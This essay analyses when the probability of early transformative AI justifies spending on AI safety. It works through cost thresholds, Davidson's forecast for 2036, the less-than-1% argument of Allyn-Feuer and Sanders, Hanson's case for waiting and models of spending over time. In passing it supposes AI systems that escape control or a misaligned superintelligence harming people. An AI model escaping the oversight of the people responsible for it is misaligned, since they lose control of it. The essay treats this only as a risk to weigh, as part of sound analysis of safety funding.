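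The large figures seem to depend on a mismatch of units. Using Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The best policy should not cost four times what it gains. Jones's equation appears to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

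If the cost covers all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Giving one future generation the same weight as Jones does brings the best level back up to roughly 5% of GDP a year, still far more than anyone spends. So the corrected model can support his conclusion that countries should spend at least 1% of GDP, but only if the risk is higher than in the baseline or people not yet born are given some weight.

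It also needs a better estimate of what the first few billion dollars would achieve. Jones had no data on this, and in his curve early spending is only moderately more effective than later spending. That may be too pessimistic for a field that still receives so little money. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world output and call the underinvestment "colossal".

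In their own model, they ask whether to build transformative AI at all. They assume it would raise economic growth to 30% a year, yet they find that a benevolent planner should refuse to build it if it carried an immediate extinction risk above 0.28%. Like the other thresholds, this one is far below one half and depends on assumptions, particularly about how much people dislike risk and how heavily they discount the future.

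### Better uses of the money

A project can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor choice, because the money might do more good elsewhere. Jones measures the cost of safety spending by the consumption that people give up, which is reasonable for a government that raises taxes to pay for it. A charity should compare the project with the best other grant it could make. If that grant would do k dollars' worth of good per dollar, the threshold becomes

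p* = k × c / (d × V)

With k = 10, the programme that had a threshold of 10% now pays only if arrival is certain.

Counting lives may make this clearer. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so $100 million would save 20,000 people. If AI might kill all 8 billion people, and the $100 million programme lowers the risk of this by 1 in 100,000, the programme saves 80,000 lives on average if transformative AI arrives in time. It therefore beats the health charity only if the chance of arrival in time is above 25%. If the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000, it saves 4 million lives on average and the threshold is 0.5%.

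This objection is correct, and a funder who ignores it will set the threshold too low. Karnofsky made the comparison in 2016 and judged that the stakes of AI more than made up for a 90% discount. But the stakes are only one part of the comparison, and the example shows that a charity could reasonably refuse funding at a 10% chance if it thought the programme was weak.

The objection raises the threshold by a factor that depends on who is acting, but it doesn't bring the threshold back to one half. An AI researcher may have no alternative as good as safety work, while a doctor who could run a vaccination campaign may have a much better one. The factor also changes over time. The first grants in a neglected field usually pay for its best projects, so d tends to fall as more money comes in, and a chance of arrival that justified the first $100 million may not justify the tenth $100 million.

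### When acting early does harm

The formula so far covers only projects whose worst outcome is wasted money. But a project can also do harm, as Karnofsky warned in 2016. A law written too early might forbid useful products or regulate a kind of system that nobody builds any more.

Suppose that a project does harm worth H if transformative AI does not arrive within the window. The threshold then becomes

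p* = (c + H) / (d × V + H)

The $100 million programme would be worth $1 billion if transformative AI arrives. If it does $200 million of harm when AI doesn't arrive, the probability needed to justify it rises from 10% to 25%. If it does $800 million of harm, that probability is 50%. A 50% threshold can therefore be right, but only for projects that do a lot of damage when they turn out to be unnecessary.

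False alarms also make people less likely to listen next time. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that a weather forecaster whose users lose patience with false alarms should wait for a higher probability than the ratio of cost to loss suggests. The adjustment helps most when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms and the forecaster can often be highly confident. A forecaster of transformative AI can rarely be that confident, so waiting for confidence may mean giving no warning at all. Marzocchi and Woo describe volcanologists at Tungurahua in Ecuador who faced this choice in 1999 and preferred to give an early alert, which led to a temporary evacuation, even if it meant losing some credibility.

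A policy may also make things worse if AI arrives early. Suppose a policy has a 75% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 25% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its average effect is half as large as if it always worked, so the probability of early arrival needed to justify it doubles. If the policy is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, the average reduction in risk, d, is negative. No probability of early arrival is then high enough to justify the policy, and the chance of early arrival is a reason to stop it.

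People disagree about which policies belong in this last group. Slowing AI development might give safety research time to catch up. But *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites work in which faster technological progress either lowers the risk of extinction or leaves it unchanged, because it can bring safety measures sooner. The paper also criticizes Jones and others for assuming without argument that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Someone who doubts this assumption should use a smaller V for every project, and someone who thinks delay is dangerous should use a negative d for projects that cause delay.

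These harms are a good reason to set a separate threshold for each kind of action. Research into how AI systems work does little damage if it proves unnecessary, so even a small chance of early arrival may justify it. A public campaign that names a year needs a higher chance, because its organisers will lose credibility if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. A law that is hard to repeal needs a higher chance still, unless it has an expiry date or its requirements depend on what AI systems can do.

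## How reliable the probability must be

A threshold of 10% is useful only to a planner who can tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance. Published estimates of the chance that advanced AI arrives within about 20 years range from 0.4% to more than 75%, although they set different thresholds for what counts as advanced AI. Nobody can test these estimates the way meteorologists test rain forecasts, by comparing hundreds of them with the actual weather. Some work is worth doing at either end of this range, so whether the disagreement matters depends on what the planner is deciding.

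### Davidson's estimate for 2036

Davidson's 2021 report imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and hears each year only how much research and computing went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability she should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. His central estimate is 8%, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

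He began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events about which we know only how often they have happened. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success, as if we had seen one success and one failure before we started counting. Counting each year since 1956 as one trial gives a 20% chance of success by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because of what the same rule implies about the past. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. He therefore replaced Laplace's starting chance of one half with a lower *first-trial probability*, 1/N. He also let the number of imaginary earlier successes vary. With more of these *virtual successes*, the starting estimate is firmer and each failure lowers it less. After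 n failures, with v virtual successes, the chance at the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

He mostly used one virtual success, which makes the arithmetic easy. The chance of failing at each of the next m trials is then a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

With his central first-trial probability of 1 in 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this is 363/379, which gives the 4% chance of AGI by 2036 worked out earlier. Davidson's own table has 4.2%. Other starting points give these results:

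| First-trial probability | Years of research needed for a 50% chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance by 2036, given failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% |

The 64 years without AGI matter surprisingly little, lowering a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1%, a forecaster would have had to believe in 1956 that it would take about 1,500 years to reach a 50% chance of AGI. Someone may believe that, but the lack of AGI so far is only weak evidence for it.

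Nearly everything therefore depends on the first-trial probability, and the evidence for 1 in 300 is thin. Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases. He thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures missing from the list. His cautious estimate was 1 in 300 and his optimistic one 1 in 50. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested a ceiling of about 1 in 130. Unsolved mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least relevant group, have about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

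### Counting researchers and computers instead of years

The increase from 4% to 8% comes from changing what counts as a trial. Success is presumably more likely in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do, so Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. Research in general had grown by about 4.3% a year, judging by the number of American researchers, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

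The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years of failure, and the next 16 count as about 40 more typical years of attempts. The earlier formula gives a chance of success of 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, which is very close to the figure Davidson reports.

In his third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. These trials were accumulating quickly because computers had been getting cheaper and developers had been spending more. This version gave about 10%. Davidson raised it to 15% after considering estimates based on the brain and evolution, mostly because he then gave half the weight to a late starting date. With a late start, serious attempts at AGI begin only once developers can afford enough computation, so the earlier decades of failure do not lower the probability.

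He gave each version a weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted sum of the three results is about 8%. He chose the weights by intuition, and he got the ends of his range by changing them along with the other inputs.

The computing version also needs a forecast of future spending. Davidson's conservative assumption was that the largest training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computation, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. For one set of inputs, using the aggressive assumption instead of the conservative one raised the chance of AGI from 7% to 13%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so developers passed the conservative figure 13 years early.

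In the calendar-year version, if AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures and ten years will remain, so the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. Someone who relied on this calculation alone would have become less concerned during the six years in which AI became able to solve most of FrontierMath. But Davidson described his result as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about how close AI has come, which he deliberately left out. His report is good evidence that 10% is not outlandish, but it can't show that 10% is more accurate than 3%.

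### The reviewers' doubts

Robin Hanson, one of three academics whose reviews accompanied the report, complained in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that the model leaves out too many important details. He thought it especially bad at estimating the chance of early arrival, and would have trusted it more for a median. If arrival is concentrated around some distant date, a curve that gives each early year a similar chance will be most wrong about those early years.

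This objection is a problem for the case for planning, which relies on the early part of the forecast. Davidson can reply that using models with several goals in sequence changed his answer for 2036 by less than a factor of two. But Hanson would not accept the models' assumption that nobody knows how many goals remain, so this is the same disagreement as in the debate over lumpy progress.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to an earlier draft that gave the chance as 7.3%. They thought the decimal place absurd for such a vague question with such subjective inputs. They wanted a wider range, and raised the possibility that no single number is justified.

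Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning under uncertainty, called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but he would not have bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people could think of many more relevant factors, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country that attacks a rival to stop it getting AGI first. He was also uncomfortable with using one probability. A coin we know to be fair and a coin about which we know nothing both get 50%, and the number hides the difference. (Karnofsky's separate remarks in 2016 about how robust 10% and 1% were are an informal way of restoring it.)

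Halpern's larger complaint was that the chance of AGI by 2036 is not very interesting in itself. People want it to decide what to do, and the report did not discuss decisions. With several credible probabilities instead of one, it is no longer obvious how to choose an action. He favoured a rule that minimises *regret*, the amount by which a choice turns out worse than the best alternative.

Davidson's published reply gives an example in which this rule makes a difference. A funder can invest in AI safety or not, with these results:

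| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose five views are equally credible. On four of them AGI is certainly far away, and on the fifth it is certainly near. Averaging them gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average and not investing is worth 1, so the funder should not invest. Under Halpern's rule, the funder instead compares the worst regret from each choice. The worst regret is 1 for investing, if AGI is far away, and 2 for not investing, if it is near, so the funder should invest.

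The regret rule protects a funder against the view under which inaction would do the most harm, but with equal weights it would give the same answer even if only one credible view in a hundred implied that AGI was near. Averaging at least takes account of how many views imply this. Halpern's version of the regret rule helps by reducing the weight of views that fit the evidence badly, but somebody still has to decide which views to include.

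### The case for less than 1%

Davidson deliberately avoided listing the steps to AGI, whereas *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is based on such a list. The paper was an entry in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran to test its views, and the contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that this is a much higher bar than great progress in AI, or even than expensive AI that outperforms people. They listed ten events that would all have to happen by 2043, and estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened.

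| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, capable robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
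| Problems caused by AI do not delay it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product of these estimates is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% would require unreasonably high estimates for the separate steps. An 80% chance at every step gives only 11%.

The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust the method, because almost any project looks hopeless if someone divides it into ten hurdles and gives each a reasonable-sounding chance of failure. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage implied about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won. One surprise proves little, but the calculation overlooks that a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people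 thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%.

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain also gives too low a result when there is another way to reach the goal. If robots stay expensive, for example, AI might design cheaper ones, or firms might reorganise their work to need fewer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both problems. They said they had chosen steps general enough to cover many routes, and that each estimate assumed a world already on course for AGI. Their figure for chips and electricity is much higher than it would be if they had considered that step alone.

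On the Effective Altruism Forum, one objection to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* was that success at one step makes success at the others more likely, so the product of the steps' probabilities is too low. The reply was that only an AGI's predecessors can help build the chip factories needed to create it, and experience with those predecessors gave no reason to expect an explosion in the construction of factories and power stations. Another comment asked what the paper's 60% for algorithms meant. If later steps reduce the chance again because the algorithms might be too slow or too expensive, the estimate may count the same difficulty twice.

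By 2026 the software steps look too pessimistic. Researchers now argue about whether existing systems already count as AGI, which few did in 2023, so a 60% chance of having the algorithms by 2043 seems low. Developers can also train a model on huge numbers of practice problems at once, so learning programming or mathematics need not take a model years, as it does a person. This works less well for jobs where each attempt takes weeks. AI that writes code generally costs less per hour than a programmer, but the step about cost concerns a system that can do almost any job, and no such system exists yet.

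The physical steps have moved less. Companies are building data centres faster than most people expected in 2023, but they are still a long way from having enough chips and electricity to do most of the world's work. Nobody sells a cheap robot that can do most manual jobs. The last five steps together have a 38% chance, and most of the period they cover is still to come. If the danger were spread evenly over the 20 years, getting through the first three years would raise this chance only to about 44%.

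Even if we generously treat the first three steps as now certain, the other seven estimates multiply to only 10%, largely because AI must be able to replace nearly all workers, including manual ones. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI that automates science could be transformative without cheap robots or enough chips for the whole economy, and it might be worth running at far more than $25 an hour. If we remove the steps for robots, chips and running costs, and keep Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's original estimates for the other seven, the result is 9%. This calculation is rough, since each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. But someone could accept much of their reasoning and still give transformative AI, in Karnofsky's looser sense, close to a 10% chance by 2043.

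### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They were writing about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but much of their argument also applies to forecasts of when AI will become transformative.

They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to AI has ever threatened humanity. The second is to calculate from known laws, as an astronomer does for the path of an asteroid, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement. They saw no evidence that anyone's judgement about this is reliable, so they regarded the resulting figures as guesses, even though the figures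 look like measurements.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that her probabilities for rare events are accurate. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to events that happen one time in a thousand. Under the Brier score, a standard measure that averages squared errors, this tenfold overestimate adds less than 0.0001 to her average score, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. She could be excellent at forecasting elections and badly wrong about rare disasters, and her record would hardly show it. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

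Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government needs better reasons than this to restrict what people can do. A person may act on a hunch, but a government should be able to justify its restrictions to citizens who don't share the hunch. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they developed this into a preference for resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand harm from many sources, together with efforts to learn more about how people use AI and what goes wrong. They oppose policies that would help if one view of AI is correct but do damage if it isn't, such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies.

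Their objection is weaker against forecasts of transformative AI's arrival than against forecasts of extinction. People forecasting arrival can look at other technologies, as Davidson did, and AI passes enough milestones every year to test some of their predictions. A 10% chance is also far easier to check than a 0.1% chance, if a forecaster answers many similar questions. Still, nobody has a track record of forecasting technological revolutions.

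The usual reply is that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. If a programme is worthwhile only when the chance of early arrival is above 10%, a government that understands this and rejects the programme is acting as though the chance were lower. Stating the number lets other people criticise it and can expose inconsistencies, such as a ministry rejecting this programme but passing a law that makes sense only if the chance is above 25%.

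This reply is right that the choice is unavoidable, but it is slightly overstated. The ministry may have rejected the programme because it doubted that the research would work, so its decision does not reveal when it expects transformative AI to arrive. It may also have no consistent view on the timing. Even if every policy implies a probability, citizens may reasonably demand better evidence for a ban than for a research grant.

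### Ranges instead of single numbers

A planner who finds 8% too precise could use the range from 1% to 18% instead. Philosophers call this an *imprecise probability*. George Boole, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, already doubted in 1854 that the strength of an expectation could be expressed as a number. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find this answer silly, so Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision and need only discuss how much.

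Using a range instead of a single probability makes it harder to choose. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim for which the evidence is vague. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, so anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. The first is a good bet if the probability is below 60% and the second is good if it is above 40%, so a person with a single probability will always want at least one of them. But someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% may see a reason to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so miss the certain $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person would have precise probabilities.

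Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. That seems right, but she then needs a rule for choosing as well as a range. The practical question is how often the rule changes what she does.

### Which decisions change

The following table shows the $100 million research programme from the threshold calculations under different assumptions about how well it works and how much harm it does. The loss it might help to prevent is still $100 trillion. The last three columns show its average net benefit, in millions of dollars, if the chance of arrival in time is 1%, 10% or 30%.

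| Version of the programme | Threshold | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of the loss by 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% | +400 | +4,900 | +14,900 |
| Lowers it by 1 in 100,000 and does $60 million of good regardless | 4% | −30 | +60 | +260 |
| Lowers it by 1 in 100,000 | 10% | −90 | 0 | +200 |
| The same, but does $200 million of harm if AI does not arrive in time | 25% | −288 | −180 | +60 |
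| The same, but does $800 million of harm if AI does not arrive in time | 50% | −882 | −720 | −360 |

A funder can approve the first version and reject the last whether the chance of early arrival is 1% or 30%. Better forecasts would not change these two decisions unless they moved the chance outside that range. Reliability matters for the three versions in the middle. Moving from 1% to 10% changes the decision on the second version, and moving from 10% to 30% changes it on the fourth. The third breaks even at 10%.

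If she considers all three probabilities equally credible, their average is about 14%. At that probability, the second and third versions are worth doing and the fourth is not. The high estimate affects the average most, because it supplies 30 of the 41 percentage points being averaged. Replacing 1% with zero would lower the average only to about 13%, while replacing 30% with 20% would lower it to about 10%. A sceptic who wants to change the funder's mind would therefore do much more by explaining why 30% is too high than by showing that the chance could be close to zero.

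Halpern's regret rule, with equal weights, gives the same five answers as averaging. In the third version, funding the programme could leave the funder at most $90 million worse off than refusing, while refusing could leave her up to $200 million worse off than funding it, so she should go ahead. In the fourth, those figures are $288 million and $60 million, so she should refuse.

The answer for the fourth version changes if the funder uses a more cautious rule and judges each option by the probability that makes its overall result worst. Because the loss from AI is so much larger than the cost of any programme, that probability is always the highest one. Under this rule, she should therefore plan as if the chance were 30% and approve the fourth version too. All of her decisions would then depend on the most alarming credible forecast, and she would accept a programme that does more harm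 than good at both of the lower probabilities.

Uncertainty about how well the programme would work may be a bigger problem for the funder than the range of probabilities. The probabilities run from 1% to 30%, a factor of 30, but the first and third versions of the programme differ by a factor of 50 in how much they reduce the risk, and nobody has published forecasts of that reduction for her to average. If she has one more month for research before deciding on the grant, she may learn more by investigating whether the programme would work than by reading another timeline forecast.

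She can also change the programme so that less depends on the forecast. The fourth version might be a law that restricts useful products if transformative AI does not appear. If an expiry date reduced that harm from $200 million to $30 million, the threshold would fall from 25% to just under 13%, and the average of her three probabilities would be enough to justify the law.

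## Whether to start now or wait for clearer signs

A research programme that is worth its cost today may be worth more in ten years, when researchers know what dangerous AI systems look like and the funder has more money. A chance of early arrival above the action threshold shows that starting now beats never starting, but starting later might be better still. Robin Hanson thinks that most of the work should wait. He gave his reasons in his 2019 interview and again in June 2022 in an essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*

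### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson expects AI to be a big part of the world eventually, and thinks it will deserve plenty of effort then. He told AI Impacts that his general rule is to wait until a problem appears in a substantial form before trying to solve it. He allows exceptions, but thinks someone has to argue for them.

One reason to wait is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody could say how advanced AI systems would work, how they would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy them. Hanson writes that knowing such details has usually been the key to controlling past systems. A funder who invests money now instead of spending it on analysis can also pay for far more analysis later.

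Hanson thinks that engineers anticipate problems well only when they have a specific design to examine. Before building a nuclear plant, they know where the pipes and struts will go, so they can go through everything that could fail, alone or in pairs, and change the design to prevent the worst results. Most other problems first appear on a small scale. Car crashes, for example, are frequent and local, so designers can learn from real ones. Hanson doubts that AI will cause many problems that people have to solve before seeing any sign of them.

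He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy, to show how odd very early preparation can be. Proposing that they build a field to study nuclear conflict would sound silly. He concludes that a field is worth building only shortly before it is needed, when the time left roughly matches the time it takes to build the field.

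He would still have some people work on AI risk, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come. He thought ten people might be enough and a hundred probably would be. He also suggested a tracking system in which experts would list the difficulties AI could not yet handle and alert everyone else when AI was getting close.

Hanson accepts that one scenario would justify starting early. If a single, uncontrollable AI system appeared suddenly, all the useful work would have to be done beforehand, and nobody would know how long they had. He considers this scenario unlikely because he expects progress to come in many small steps. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he is puzzled that many experts also reject the scenario but still treat the work as urgent.

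### Which arguments need AI to be far away

Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and his argument about savings depends heavily on that. A dollar invested at 5% a year after inflation grows to about $131 in a century but only $1.63 in ten years.

Hanson's argument about fields also depends on when AI arrives. If it takes 10 to 15 years to train researchers and set up institutions, a funder who expects AI in 150 years can wait a long time before starting. But Ord's median is about 12 years away, and the median among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is roughly 30. Someone who accepts either forecast and applies Hanson's test should already be building the field. Supporters of the work also accept that the date matters. A safety researcher writes in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* that AI safety would be unimportant if AI were 500 years away and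 another world-changing technology were due in 20.

Since 2019, the argument about concrete designs has partly become a reason to start now. Researchers can already study systems that some people call AGI. As Karnofsky argued in 2016, transformative AI is more likely to resemble present systems if it arrives soon. If it does resemble them, present systems are the concrete examples that Hanson wanted to wait for.

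Other parts of his case would matter even if AI were ten years away. He worries about crying wolf. Enthusiasts for space colonisation have said for 50 years that its time has come, and he fears that nobody will believe them when it does. This is a good reason to say that AI *could* arrive soon rather than that it *will*, but a much weaker reason to delay research that gets little publicity.

The essay also argues that competition, liability insurance and the usual safeguards against coups in firms and armies would limit the harm from AI systems that escape control. If so, the stakes are lower and the threshold for acting is higher, whenever such systems arrive. The argument for waiting depends on the author's belief that clear signs will come before it is too late.

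### Lead time and the chance of being late

Work that takes L years will come too late with probability F(L), even if it starts today. If the planner first waits W years, the probability rises to F(W + L). The next table shows this probability for a field that takes ten years to build, using the three forecasts that share a median of 20 years.

| | Start now | Start in 5 years | Start in 10 years |
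|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 29% | 41% | 50% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 24% | 39% | 50% |
| Normal | 0.6% | 11% | 50% |

Waiting ten years is a bad idea on all three forecasts, including the one that resembles Hanson's picture of predictable progress. A planner who is nearly certain that AI will take about 20 years can wait a while, but she still has to leave ten years for building. Hanson asks in his essay why anyone would hurry if progress is smooth. The answer is that some preparation takes so long that it has to start before the problem appears, which is also why Karnofsky considered 20 years soon for a philanthropist.

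Waiting for a sign instead of a fixed date helps only if the sign leaves enough time to finish the project before transformative AI arrives. That seems quite possible for a project that takes two years. For one that takes 15, somebody would have to recognise the sign while AI still looked a long way off, and most people would probably dispute it.

Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until transformative AI arrives, when it will be too late for anything but hasty, blunt responses. The forecasts so far support him, since they have moved a great deal but well-informed people still give medians decades apart.

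### What a clearer sign is worth

Even an imperfect sign can be worth waiting for if it might change what a funder does. For example, the programme that costs $100 million would do $1 billion of good if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. If the chance of that is 20%, funding the programme now is worth $100 million on average, after subtracting the cost.

Suppose that in five years the funder will learn for certain whether AI will arrive within the period. If it will, she can spend the $100 million then and gain $900 million. If not, she keeps her money. If the delay does not make the programme less effective, waiting is worth 20% of $900 million, or $180 million. Waiting remains the better choice unless the delay reduces the programme's benefit by more than 40%.

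The answer changes if the sign is less reliable. Suppose it appears in only half of the cases where AI is on its way, and never otherwise. If five years pass without the sign, the chance of arrival within the period falls from 20% to 11% (10/90). This is still above the programme's 10% threshold, so she would fund it anyway. She gains nothing by waiting, and is worse off if the delay makes the programme even slightly less effective.

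So the value of waiting depends on whether the funder would keep her money if a sign failed to appear. That is more likely if the programme is barely worth funding, or if it is expensive and hard to reverse. For cheap work with a threshold of 0.2%, hardly any sign could change her mind, so she may as well start.

Some information also comes only from doing the work. A team that tries to make today's systems safe will learn which methods fail, while a funder who waits depends on others to do that work.

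### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, accepted much of the case for waiting but applied it only to some kinds of work. He called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later find that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He therefore thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

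Other work is worth more the earlier it happens:

- Setting direction. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, correcting it early saves more years of wasted effort.
- Improving skills and organisations. A researcher who trains early has longer to use what she has learned, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards.
- Growth. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse.
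- Work that has to happen in sequence. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many people they hire. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and trained people, because they can be redirected. This partly answers Hanson's example, because although people in the year 1000 could have done nothing useful about nuclear deterrence, they could have founded a library.

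Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later decades. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible or would attract academics to the field. One commenter went further, arguing that a movement that only talks about research will attract people who like to do the same.

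The advice in Ord's 2014 paper relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. The decade he had in mind is now over, and his own median for transformative AI is much closer. By the paper's reasoning, direct work should now get a larger share of effort than it did then, because researchers can see the problem more clearly and early investments have less time to grow.

### How much of a budget to spend now

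Suppose a funder has a budget of 1, and any money she saves will double. With probability p, transformative AI arrives before the money has doubled, and her savings are useless. If AI arrives later, she spends everything she has saved, and the work she paid for earlier is still just as useful. The benefit is the logarithm of the total work done, so each doubling of the work adds the same benefit.

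If she spends a share s now, the total is s if AI arrives early and s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s if it arrives late. She should choose s to maximise

p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(2 − s)

The best s is where moving a little more money to the present gains as much in the early case as it loses in the late one:

p/s = (1 − p)/(2 − s), so s = 2p

A 20% chance of early arrival therefore justifies spending 40% of the budget now, and a chance of 50% or more justifies spending all of it. The share is larger than the probability because work done now helps whether transformative AI arrives early or late, while savings help only if it arrives late.

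If savings grow by a factor g instead of doubling, and early work keeps only a fraction k of its value when AI arrives late, the best share is

s = p / (1 − k/g)

again up to the whole budget. For p = 20%, this gives:

| Savings grow by a factor of | Early work keeps its full value | It keeps half | It becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| 4 | 27% | 23% | 20% |

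Hanson's two main reasons for waiting are that savings grow and that early work may be irrelevant. Both lower the share of the budget a planner should spend now, but neither can bring it below p, the chance that transformative AI arrives early. If p is 20%, she should spend 20% of the budget now, even if that work is certain to be useless if AI arrives later.

The logarithm makes having done nothing infinitely bad, so some spending now is always right. That conclusion is too strong if other people have already done some work. Suppose their work is worth b times what her budget could pay for today, and keeps its value. With savings that double and no obsolescence, the best share to spend now becomes 2p(1 + b) − b, or zero if that is negative. At p = 20%, she should spend 10% of her budget now if b is 0.5, and nothing if b is 1. So somebody can accept a 20% chance of early arrival and still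 sensibly wait, provided the field is not neglected.

What counts as "early" also depends on the investment's rate of return. Savings double in about eight and a half years at 8.5% a year but take 35 years at 2%, and p is the chance that transformative AI arrives before they double.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this problem in much more detail. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk by people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings, to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. As preparation increases, that chance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

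Their main assumptions were:

- The funder starts with $4 billion.
- Savings grow by 20% a year at first, and the rate falls to 8.5%.
- Research loses about 3% of its value each year, and influence loses about half of its value every three years.
- Doubling the spending on research in a year produces only 1.23 times as much new research.
- A discount of 2% a year covers other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

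They varied the date of AGI and the difficulty of making it safe. If AGI had arrived in 2022, it would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows the best average share of the remaining money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
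| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

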